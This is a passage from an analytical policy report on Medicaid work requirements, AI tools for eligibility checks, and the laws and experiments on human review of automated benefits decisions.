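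States will check compliance when someone applies and at every renewal, now every six months. America's Essential Hospitals' *CMS Guidance on WFTCL Eligibility Redeterminations* gives the example of someone whose coverage began on 1 November 2026. That coverage would have run until the end of October 2027 but will now end on 30 April 2027 unless the state renews it.

States may also be stricter than the law requires. Most plan to check a single month, but Indiana and New Hampshire will require people to comply in every month between renewals. Suppose a waitress has a 90% chance of getting enough work in any given month, independent of other months. Her chance of passing falls from 90% with a one-month check to about 53% (0.9⁶) if she must comply in all six months.

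Supporters expect the policy to move people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, according to Michigan Public (2026). CMS expected 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected that between 4.9 million and 10.1 million people would lose it in 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026).

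### Twice the checks, few extra staff

Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*, surveyed the 43 affected Medicaid programmes between January and March 2026 and held focus groups with officials from eight of them. These officials thought that existing data could settle the status of 60% to 80% of current enrollees. Someone would have to obtain further evidence about the rest, twice a year:

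lowest estimate = 18.5 million × 20% × 2 = 7.4 million cases a year

highest estimate = 18.5 million × 40% × 2 = 14.8 million cases a year

If each case took half an hour, which is only a guess, this would be a year's work for about 2,300 to 4,600 full-time staff. Only 14 of the 43 programmes planned to increase their staff capacity, some through overtime or contractors. Nine had no such plans and 20 hadn't decided.

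Better data would reduce the work, but 29 programmes reported in the survey that they lacked the time to connect new data sources. In the focus groups, some officials also said they had too few staff to make system changes that would have saved staff time.

CMS published the detailed federal rules, *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), at the start of June, seven months before the deadline. States had already committed tens of millions of dollars to contractors. Kinda Serafi, a consultant who advises states, told Governing that the rules were a "significant policy pivot" from what states had expected. The rules defined medical frailty more narrowly, so states might no longer be able to identify exempt people automatically, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026).

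The rules also restricted self-declaration, in which people simply state that they comply. In the survey, 29 programmes had planned to allow it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), people may now generally use it only once while they stay enrolled, and after that they need documents.

The changes will cost an estimated $15 million per state on average, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations* (2026). That is about $645 million for all 43 programmes. The federal government is providing $200 million in grants, and technology companies have pledged more than $600 million in support, according to CMS (2026). The companies' help may be useful, but it also gives them a good way to win customers who have no time to compare products.

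### Which mistakes cost the state money

A state that keeps ineligible people on Medicaid risks federal penalties for improper payments. Officials in the focus groups said they were taking new penalties into account as they programmed their systems. They expected to be more cautious about which data they accept, and wondered what kind of self-declaration would satisfy an auditor. If a state asks for more proof than it needs, most of the harm falls on eligible people, as it does under the SNAP error rate.

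Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Michelle Mello and the doctoral student Himaja Nagireddy. They argue that states using AI tools to predict eligibility will probably have to choose whether to risk dropping eligible people or keeping ineligible ones.

The choice comes down to a single number. Suppose a tool estimates the probability p that someone meets the requirement. A state that wants to keep its expected cost down should treat the person as eligible when

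p > K ÷ (K + D)

where K is the cost of keeping an ineligible person and D the cost of dropping an eligible one. If the state considers the two mistakes equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If it fears the federal penalty four times as much, the cut-off rises to 80%.

Suppose the tool correctly estimates that each of 1,000 people has a 70% chance of being eligible. With a 50% cut-off, the state keeps all of them, including 300 who don't qualify, while raising the cut-off to 80% drops them all, including 700 who do. A contractor could make this change in a settings file without anyone on Medicaid knowing. A state that uses such a tool should publish the cut-off and explain it.

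### Six states with AI plans

Six states said in the survey that they would use AI for the work requirement: Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Another 21 programmes hadn't made a final decision.

| Planned use of AI | States |
|---|---|
| Processing documents and improving data matching | 5 |
| Supporting eligibility staff | 4 |
| Automating more work behind the scenes | 3 |
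| Dealing directly with applicants and enrollees | 3 |
| Searching medical claims for signs of frailty | 2 |

New Mexico's AI tools will help verify pay stubs, volunteer timesheets and college class schedules, according to Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*. The tools will also help connect the state's eligibility system to its new medical claims system.

Thirty programmes planned to keep their existing vendors, and none planned to replace its vendor outright, though six would also bring in a new one. A normal tender takes too long to meet the January deadline, and many of the new products are untested. AI can read documents faster than a clerk, but only if the documents exist, and one state pointed out that the tools on offer probably couldn't supply data on the people it expected to have the most trouble with, such as gig workers, homeless people and medically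 frail people.

### What happened in 2018 and 2023

Sixteen of the thirty programmes that are keeping their vendors use Deloitte. Mello and Nagireddy note that Deloitte's earlier eligibility systems made enough mistakes to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. The complaints don't establish wrongdoing, but the mistakes were real and came to light in 2023, when states resumed removing people from Medicaid after a pandemic-era pause. Failures in automated systems harmed thousands of people and cost states millions of dollars in vendor and legal fees. This history is a reason to worry about the vendors' testing, but it isn't evidence of how well a language model would read a pay stub.

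States also had problems other than software in 2023. According to the Northern Plains Independent, more than half of enrollees lost coverage in Montana and four other states, and about 68% of the Montanans who lost it did so for procedural reasons.

Some people think such figures exaggerate the harm. Opportunity Arkansas' *Are Arkansans really losing Medicaid coverage for “paperwork issues”?* argues that the state had asked people only to fill in a little information, sign a form and return it. It suggests that many had gone back to work and "no longer needed or wanted the benefits". This must be true of some people, but the group admits to speculating about why people didn't respond, and an unreturned form doesn't show whether someone has a new employer's health plan or never got the letter.

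Arkansas tried a Medicaid work requirement in 2018, and New Hampshire did the same soon afterwards. Ben Sommers, a Harvard economist, told PBS News in *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* that tens of thousands of people in the two states lost coverage or were about to. Research on earlier work requirements found that they didn't lead more people to get jobs. Many of those who lost coverage hadn't heard of the rules or couldn't manage the paperwork. Arkansas published enrolment data at the time, but for Nebraska the public has to rely on federal enrolment figures that are six months old.

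### How Nebraska decides a case

Nebraska applied the requirement to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing enrollees from 1 July. About 70,000 adults are subject to it. A typical case goes like this:

1. The state's computer system searches the records it already has, such as wages. If these show that the person earns enough or is exempt, the person doesn't have to prove it. The state says it can confirm compliance this way for about three-quarters of the people affected.
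2. If the records don't settle the question, the state asks the person for information. Under the federal rules, people have 30 days after a notice of noncompliance to show that they comply or are exempt.
3. A caseworker deals with the response. Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, said that "the applicant, enrollee, caseworker and system all work together", according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*.
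4. The state sends a notice of its decision. Someone who loses coverage can appeal.

Step 1 can work very well. After a plant in Dawson County closed, for example, Nebraska automatically excused all the county's residents from the requirement, using only their addresses.

The caseworker in step 3 is a weaker safeguard than she appears, because when someone doesn't reply, she has no new evidence to judge and can correct a mistake only if she has time to look for the person. Nebraska Governor Jim Pillen said in December 2025 that the state "won't be adding workforce" for the new rules, and in July 2026 he froze hiring across the state government. The state did budget $8.2 million over two years for contractors to carry out its Medicaid changes, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). Nebraska created much of this pressure itself, since it could have waited until January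 like most other states.

### The first results

Nebraska's health department called the launch "very successful". Its figures come from the same early months as those in Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026).

| Who highlighted it | Result | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Affected applicants who met the requirement or were excluded from it | 86% |
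| The state | Existing enrollees who kept coverage | 93% |
| Georgetown CCF | People who lost coverage or were refused it | At least 1,090 |
| Georgetown CCF | Share of losses at renewal due to missing information | 92% |
| Georgetown CCF | Share of clearly explained refusals of applicants that were procedural | 84% |
| Georgetown CCF | Applicants who couldn't enrol for "any other reason" | 4,434 |

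The state's 93% can't be a share of all 70,000 people, because most of them hadn't yet come up for renewal. Georgetown CCF reports that 2,449 people kept their coverage through work or another activity, and that 61% of everyone who kept it was exempt. If the 2,449 made up the other 39%, about 6,300 people kept their coverage. If those 6,300 are the state's 93%, roughly 6,750 people had gone through renewal, about a tenth of the 70,000, and about 470 had lost coverage.

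That leaves about 620 refused applicants among the 1,090. If they are the 14% who failed, the state's figure for applicants covers only about 4,400 people. That figure almost certainly excludes the 4,434 unexplained refusals, because more than 31,000 people would have had to apply within a few months for all of those refusals to fit into 14% of applicants.

Many of the 4,434 may have earned too much to qualify or lived in another state. But if all of them had failed the work requirement, the success rate for applicants would be about 43%, not 86%. These are rough reconstructions, but nobody can call the launch a success or a failure until Nebraska explains the 4,434.

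The renewal figures look better. If 7% of people lost coverage at each renewal, about 9,500 of the 70,000 would lose it within a year, well below an outside estimate of 30,000. The next renewals could go worse, though, because people who have used their one self-declaration will need documents. Nebraska began with a generous self-declaration policy, and Georgetown CCF's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) warned in May that other states shouldn't take Nebraska's early months as a preview.

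A procedural denial isn't necessarily wrongful. Some of the people who didn't reply probably weren't working and had no exemption, so they would have lost coverage anyway. The state could estimate how many by contacting a random sample of those who didn't reply. In late November, Galewitz (2026) reported in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that data from the months after the launch had reinforced concerns about red tape. Nebraska wasn't among the six states that planned to use AI, and Georgetown CCF attributes the losses to paperwork.

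### Eli McCreary's missed scan

Eli McCreary of Omaha was 64 and had just learned that he had kidney cancer when a hospital called to say he no longer had Medicaid. The hospital would cancel his appointments unless he paid for them himself. He told NPR that he called for help, and a representative said he hadn't met the work requirement. He cancelled a CT scan and other tests, and a delayed appointment with a doctor who visits Omaha set him back another month.

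McCreary also has diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and an addiction treatment programme had discharged him in March. He appears to fit the medical exemption in more than one way. A check of his medical records might have shown this, though states often have no claims data for people who enrolled recently.

In Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), Gonshorowski called appeals the "ultimate bellwether" and said he would judge the process largely by how many people appeal after losing coverage. Many appeals would be a bad sign, but the count would miss wrong decisions that nobody appealed. In Michigan, claimants never appealed most of the false fraud findings. People also need to be able to find out what went wrong. When Tradeoffs tested Nebraska's help line, its reporters had long waits, a dropped call and trouble reaching the Spanish-language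 line.

### Which tasks suit AI

Mello and Nagireddy don't want states to avoid AI. They advise starting with tasks that it does well:

| Task | Their view |
|---|---|
| Looking up a county's unemployment rate or someone's Medicare enrolment | Suitable, because the data are structured and reliable |
| Combining several sources under rules set in advance | Suitable, even if the data are imperfect |
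| Finding a fact in a scanned pay stub or a doctor's handwritten notes | Suitable for a language model that passes uncertain cases to a person |
| Deciding whether someone is medically frail | Riskier, because it takes judgement |

This seems like sound advice. A clerk can check in seconds whether a pay stub shows $640. Medical frailty is harder to judge, because two careful doctors might disagree about whether someone's condition "significantly" impairs their ability to work. A diagnosis code can settle the easy cases, but a missing code proves little about someone who couldn't afford to see a doctor before applying.

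Mello and Nagireddy also suggest letting AI approve eligible people automatically, which would free staff for harder cases. As with North Carolina's automatic unemployment payments, the state would bear the cost of a mistaken approval, which here could be up to six months of coverage.

They also want more competition among AI vendors, so that states don't stay with companies whose systems have failed. That would help in the long run, but a state that starts seeking bids now won't have a new system by January.

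### Angelica from Kern Family Health Care

Kern Family Health Care, a Bakersfield health plan that covers Medicaid patients in Kern County, California, is using AI to help members stay enrolled. It has spent about $370,000 on software from a startup, Careforce. The software's AI agent, "Angelica", phones members when their renewals are due and books appointments for help with the paperwork. The plan says it would otherwise need 40 more full-time workers (Kreidler, 2026, *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*).

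Vanessa Barahona, who cleans offices, got one of these calls in the spring. Angelica spoke Spanish with her, made an appointment and later rescheduled it around her job. Barahona renewed in time and said it had felt like talking to a real person. The plan introduced her to the reporter, so she may not be typical. One good call also doesn't show how many people would have lost coverage without the software.

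Still, this is a promising use of AI. It addresses the problem that caused most of Nebraska's reported losses, and a missed call leaves the member no worse off. The main danger is probably bad advice, such as telling someone she is exempt when she isn't. The plan also has a financial reason to keep people enrolled, since the state pays it to cover them. County officials decide whether to renew coverage, and federal rules forbid health plans from making that decision.

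### An optional delay until July

On 13 November 2026 CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. States that choose it must tell CMS by 11 December. They must still check whether people meet the work requirement, but they won't deny or end anyone's coverage solely for failing it. *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) reported that by 20 November four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the option. PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026) reported that at the end of the month many recipients still didn't know when the rules would affect them.

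States that take the option also won't face penalties for errors related to the work requirement during the period, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement*. But these states will still send questions and notices, and some people may give up on Medicaid because they wrongly think they no longer qualify. The Center wants states to explain the delay in a cover sheet, since most won't have time to rewrite their letters.

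The delay also lets states test their systems on real cases before anyone loses coverage, for instance by contacting a random sample of the people the software would have dropped. Michigan and Australia learned how often their systems were wrong only after sending the bills.

Congress could still remove the requirement. Democrats, who won majorities in November, have said they will repeal the Medicaid changes within their first 100 hours in office in January, but Trump could veto the repeal.

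## Human review: what laws require and what experiments find

Officials in Nebraska, at the Home Office and at the Department of Veterans Affairs have defended their software by saying that people still take part in the decisions. Laws in Europe and federal rules in the United States rely on the same safeguard, but none of them sets a minimum time for reviewing a benefits case or a minimum number of reviewers. Experiments give only limited support to the idea that a person will catch a computer's mistakes.

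### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. Refusing a benefit is one example. An organisation can make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with the person makes them necessary, or if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A benefits agency will usually need to rely on such a law. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions* that the rule is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

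The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency could pay someone to click "approve". The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A woman known as OQ couldn't get credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied information about her, and SCHUFA refused to explain how it had calculated her score. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

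By this reasoning, a benefits agency probably can't avoid Article 22 by having officials sign off on scores that they nearly always follow. But the court didn't say how often officials must depart from a score, or how long they must spend on a file. It is also unclear how the ruling would apply to a model like the Dutch one, which only selected families for a manual check. A court might not consider selection serious enough for Article 22 to apply, even if the check could ruin a family.

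### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must design such systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. The agency must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could be read as including enough time, but the Act doesn't specify how much. For some biometric identification, the Act requires at least two people to confirm a match.

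These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the category that covers benefits (National Law Review; Leaseurope). The delay is meant to give standards bodies and national regulators time to prepare, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. European benefits agencies don't have to meet the Act's oversight requirements until December 2027, and even then the requirements will generally not cover software that only follows rules written by people, as Michigan's and Robodebt's did.

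### The UK moves from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* generally lets organisations make serious decisions by computer alone if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. These rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

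A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define this phrase, but it lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of cases do or don't qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, has proposed a test in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) The official should:

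- assess the decision before it takes effect
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits
- take into account the data behind the decision.

This applies to every decision, so checking a sample isn't enough, and designing the software doesn't count as involvement. It is the most demanding description of human review in these rules, though it doesn't mention time.

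An agency that fails the test hasn't necessarily broken the law, but its decisions count as "solely automated" and it must offer the safeguards, including human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards* (2026) says this intervention happens after the decision and only if the person asks for it. The agency has a month to respond, or three for complex requests, which is a long wait for someone who needs the money for rent. Intervention on request also doesn't help people like the thousands in Michigan who never appealed. The ICO also advises agencies to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. This advice would have helped Michigan and Australia, which both kept losing appeals without changing the rule that caused the losses.

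The draft is less clear about simple software. The ICO's *What is ADM* confirms that a system doesn't need to use AI to be covered. But the ICO also thinks that automatically applying a rule a human has already set may not be a "decision", and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. Robodebt's averaging may or may not count as a decision, because it evaluated people's earnings but used a rule that officials had chosen in advance.

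In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, and a legally required code of practice is to follow. Current practice varies a good deal. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, and 67% said they did significant checking. Organisations have an incentive to say they check, and the figures don't show how many errors the checks found.

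### The US memorandum and its waivers

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued on 3 April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that deciding who gets federal benefits, detecting fraud and imposing benefit penalties all qualify. Agencies can't avoid this label by adding a human reviewer, which makes the memorandum harder to evade than Article 22.

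An agency with high-impact AI must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer a timely human review or appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. It had until 3 April 2026 to document this, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply. But the oversight only has to be "suitable for high-impact use cases", and the memorandum leaves the agency to work out what that means.

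Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a huge backlog could argue that almost any check that takes time is such an impediment. Agencies must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. FedScoop found few waivers in agencies' published lists of AI systems. In one, the Energy Department waived an independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But several departments, including Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, had not yet posted updated lists.

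The memorandum also has large gaps. It exempts small, short pilots if the chief AI officer approves them. It doesn't cover software that only follows rules set by people, and it gives the public no enforceable rights. It doesn't bind the states, which handle most of the unemployment, SNAP and Medicaid cases described in earlier sections.

| | What the official must do or have | Minimum time or staffing for benefits cases | Covers software with fixed rules? |
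|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence, not near-automatic agreement with a score | None | Yes |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Competence, training, authority and support | None | Generally not |
| UK Act and draft guidance | Assess every case, with authority to change the result | None | Sometimes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight "suitable" for the use | None | No |

A regulator could still check whether the review is plausible by dividing officials' working time by the number of cases they sign off. If they have ten minutes per case and a file takes 20 minutes to read, they can't be taking all the relevant data into account, even if the agency's procedures require it.

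### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that even having plenty of time wouldn't solve the problem. His 2021 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made by computer alone, some require that an official have the final say, and others call for "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the system and can override it. Green argues that they all depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly can't do.

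He cites evidence that officials both accept bad advice from software and reject good advice. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to do so in ways that detain more people and treat Black defendants more harshly.

Some regulators look for frequent overrides as a sign that review is real, but the number of overrides reveals very little. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 50 and leaves no errors. A reviewer who overrides 50 at random will on average correct 2.5 errors and spoil 47.5 good recommendations, which leaves 95 errors, nearly twice as many as before. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

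e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct results that she spoils. If the software is wrong 5% of the time and she corrects 60% of its errors, she must spoil fewer than about 3.2% of the correct results to do any good. If it is wrong 20% of the time, she can spoil up to 15%. Better software therefore needs a more careful reviewer. (The formula treats all errors as equally bad. An agency that lets reviewers cancel debts but not create them might reasonably accept more spoiled results, because the state would bear the cost.)

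Green also objects that a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes people comfortable with bad software. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use scores if they may inform only sentences that judges would have chosen anyway. To improve sentences, scores must sometimes change them, and then errors in the scores matter.

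Human oversight also makes it easier to blame the official who signed the decision, even though managers and vendors chose the software and the workload. Michigan's examiners, for example, had to follow the same rules as the computer.

Green doesn't want agencies to leave everything to computers. He would make an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval through a public process before using it. That process would be slow, and in March 2020 a state with hundreds of thousands of new claims could hardly have waited. An emergency exemption that expired after a few months would mostly solve that problem. M-25-21 already requires a similar written assessment, but an official inside the agency reviews it and another accepts the risk, so the public has no say in the approval.

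### Do officials defer to computers?

Green's claim that people are bad at judging algorithms has better support than the narrower claim that officials automatically trust them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested the narrower claim in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust algorithms more than human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

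Neither the first experiment, with 605 people, nor the second, with 904, found automation bias. But in the second, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective trust. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually wary of discrimination.

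These results are good evidence that officials don't generally favor advice from computers over advice from experts. They don't show that officials check advice from either source well, because an official who accepts bad advice from both would look unbiased in this design.

Snow's interviews in *From satisficing to artificing* also suggest that frontline officials rarely deferred to algorithmic tools. Most commonly, they combined a tool's output with their own judgement, and less often they ignored the tool. But people may not notice their own deference, or may not want to admit it to an interviewer.

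Much of the disagreement may come from who took part in the experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to judge unfamiliar matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias.

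This is encouraging for agencies with experienced staff, but less so for agencies under pressure to process more cases. Officials who must close a certain number of cases a day have something in common with online workers paid by the task. New recruits, whom agencies often hire to clear a backlog, may also be more like the online workers than like the experts.

### Reviewing against the clock

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a small experiment on how time pressure affects pathologists' use of AI advice. Twenty-eight trained experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. They made 560 assessments with the advice, half of them under time pressure. The average score for how closely they followed the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it. Their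 confidence in their answers hardly changed (3.65 against 3.63 out of 5).

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment, used a threshold of 25% to separate right estimates from wrong ones. The advice led experts to move their estimates across this threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, about 7% of the 560 assessments. The rate of abandoning right answers was the same with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger under pressure.

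The 7% figure understates how often experts gave in to bad advice. It is 38 divided by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so bad advice could not have spoiled a right answer. A better measure would divide the 38 by the smaller number of cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Human review depends on how much effort a correction takes, as well as how much time reviewers have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Agencies often make it more work to disagree with the computer. Michigan's consultants wanted examiners to get a manager's approval only when they disagreed with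 it, and Nevada investigates when a referee changes a draft. Each policy has a sensible purpose, but officials with many cases left to close will notice that agreeing is faster.

### Advice from language models

The experiment closest to benefits casework involved a chatbot from Nava, a company that builds software for public services. Researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and gave them hard but realistic multiple-choice questions about benefits. Some caseworkers saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%.

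Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without the chatbot and 76% correctly when its suggestions were 96% to 100% accurate. They would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. Most of their mistakes with the chatbot came from rejecting correct suggestions, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The caseworkers' 49% accuracy is just as important for human review. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the figure doesn't measure everyday accuracy. But someone who gets half the hard questions wrong will often be unable to tell whether the chatbot has answered them correctly. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot raised accuracy by 40% on average and helped most with the hardest scenarios. Caseworkers also tended to use it less as a 14-week pilot went on, so benefits found in an experiment may not last in an office.

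Doctors have shown both problems. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials. In one by Goh and colleagues, published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those who had it scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, too small a difference to be significant, although GPT-4 did much better by itself. Everett and colleagues got better results in a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians and a system designed for collaboration:

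| How the clinicians worked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| With conventional resources | 75% |
| AI gave its opinion after the clinician | 82% |
| AI gave its opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Clinicians did better with the AI's help, but there was no sign that they improved on its own answers.

People also followed bad advice from AI. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing problems, sometimes with predictions from an AI model (not a language model) that the researchers had deliberately biased. Accuracy fell from 73% without AI to about 62% with the biased predictions. Adding images meant to explain the predictions raised it only to about 64%.

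### How far this resembles casework

These findings conflict less than they appear to. People have trouble telling good advice from bad, which is Green's main point, so they reject a lot of good advice and accept a lot of bad advice. Which mistake is more common depends on the person, the task and the quality of the advice.

Experiments differ from casework in ways that could make real review either better or worse than the experiments suggest. A caseworker may know the local employers, can phone the claimant and has a professional duty to get the case right. Participants in an experiment usually get a fixed file and can't obtain more evidence. But researchers include many wrong suggestions so that they have enough errors to study, while an official who has seen 300 correct summaries in a row has less reason to doubt the next one. Few experiments last long enough to capture this effect, and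 few make participants answer to a manager with a monthly target.

Most of the experiments also test what happens when a computer gives wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes these errors of commission from errors of omission, in which people miss something that the computer did not flag. Omissions are the main worry with the Home Office's interview summaries, but the trials with doctors and caseworkers provide little evidence about them.

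### What makes review better

One way to improve review is to have officials reach their own view before they see the computer's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, studies have found that this reduces over-reliance. The evidence is fairly good for laboratory tasks, but Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the AI's opinion first and showing it second, so the order may matter less for experts. Showing advice afterwards also slows people down, according to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). An agency that bought software to save reading time would lose most of the saving if officials had to decide every case twice, but it could reserve independent judgements for adverse decisions or for a random sample.

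Explanations have a weaker record. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and the images in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues hardly helped. But *Trusting the Tool* also describes evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the whole task. If software reports that someone earned $640, an official can check it in seconds against a picture of the payslip with that figure highlighted, whereas a paragraph about why someone seems likely to be a fraudster gives the official nothing to check. Training alone isn't enough either, since Green reports that automation bias persists even when people are trained and told to verify the output.

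Agencies can also plant known errors among the cases and count how many their reviewers catch. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. There is little evidence on whether this makes benefits officials more careful, but it would measure c in the formula above, which almost no agency knows. If officials caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably be between about 60% and 80%. An agency should use closed or invented cases so that no one loses benefits because of a missed error. It would also need to plant omissions as well as wrong facts, and to include correct cases to see how many the reviewers wrongly change.

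The argument for smaller caseloads relies more on arithmetic than on experiments. An official can't find an error in a document she has no time to open, but nobody has established how many more errors officials would catch with each extra minute. The pathology experiment suggests that haste makes mistakes larger, though it was small and involved a single task. Extra time also achieves little if officials aren't free to use their judgment. Dutch tax officials, for instance, had to apply the all-or-nothing rule to whatever they found.

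Using AI well may take more time. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who had GPT-4 made better treatment decisions than doctors without it, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. An agency that adopts AI to process cases faster is unlikely to plan for the extra time.

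## What the cases share and where they differ

Only two of the eight cases, Michigan's fraud findings and Robodebt, fully match the usual picture of an agency that automates, stops checking and ignores warnings. Australia appears twice in the table because its payment cancellations had different causes from Robodebt. California's frozen accounts represent the unemployment cases after 2020. The table gives the time from a system's first use to the first official finding of a fault, or to the first published evidence of one if there is no official finding.

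| Case | Source of pressure | Technique | What the machine decided | Human review before effect | Who had to prove the facts | Time until fault publicly established | What stopped or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings, 2013–15 | Staff cuts, fraud losses, old claims | Fixed rules, data matching | Fraud, penalty and collection | None for 40,195 findings, weak for the rest | Claimant | About 2 years | Lawyers, press, federal regulator |
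| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Savings target | Data matching, averaging | Whether a debt existed, and its size | None in the first online phase, limited later | Recipient | Over 4 years | Federal Court cases |
| Australian payment cancellations, 2022–24 | None evident | Fixed rules | Whether a payment ended | Not the individual consideration the law required | Job seeker | Over 3 years | The department's own pause |
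| Dutch risk model, from 2013 | Savings target, checks that had to pay for themselves | Learned risk score | Whom officials checked | Yes, under an all-or-nothing rule | Parents | About 7 years | Inquiries, and a court's new reading of the law |
| California frozen accounts, 2020–21 | Surge in claims, then fraud losses | Fraud score | Whose payments stopped | None possible at that scale | Claimant | About 2 months | Claimants proved their identity; changes to the score unknown |
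| Veterans Affairs contracts, 2025 | 30-day deadline | Language model | Which contracts to suggest cancelling | Yes, says the department; time spent unknown | Unknown | Under 3 months | Unknown |
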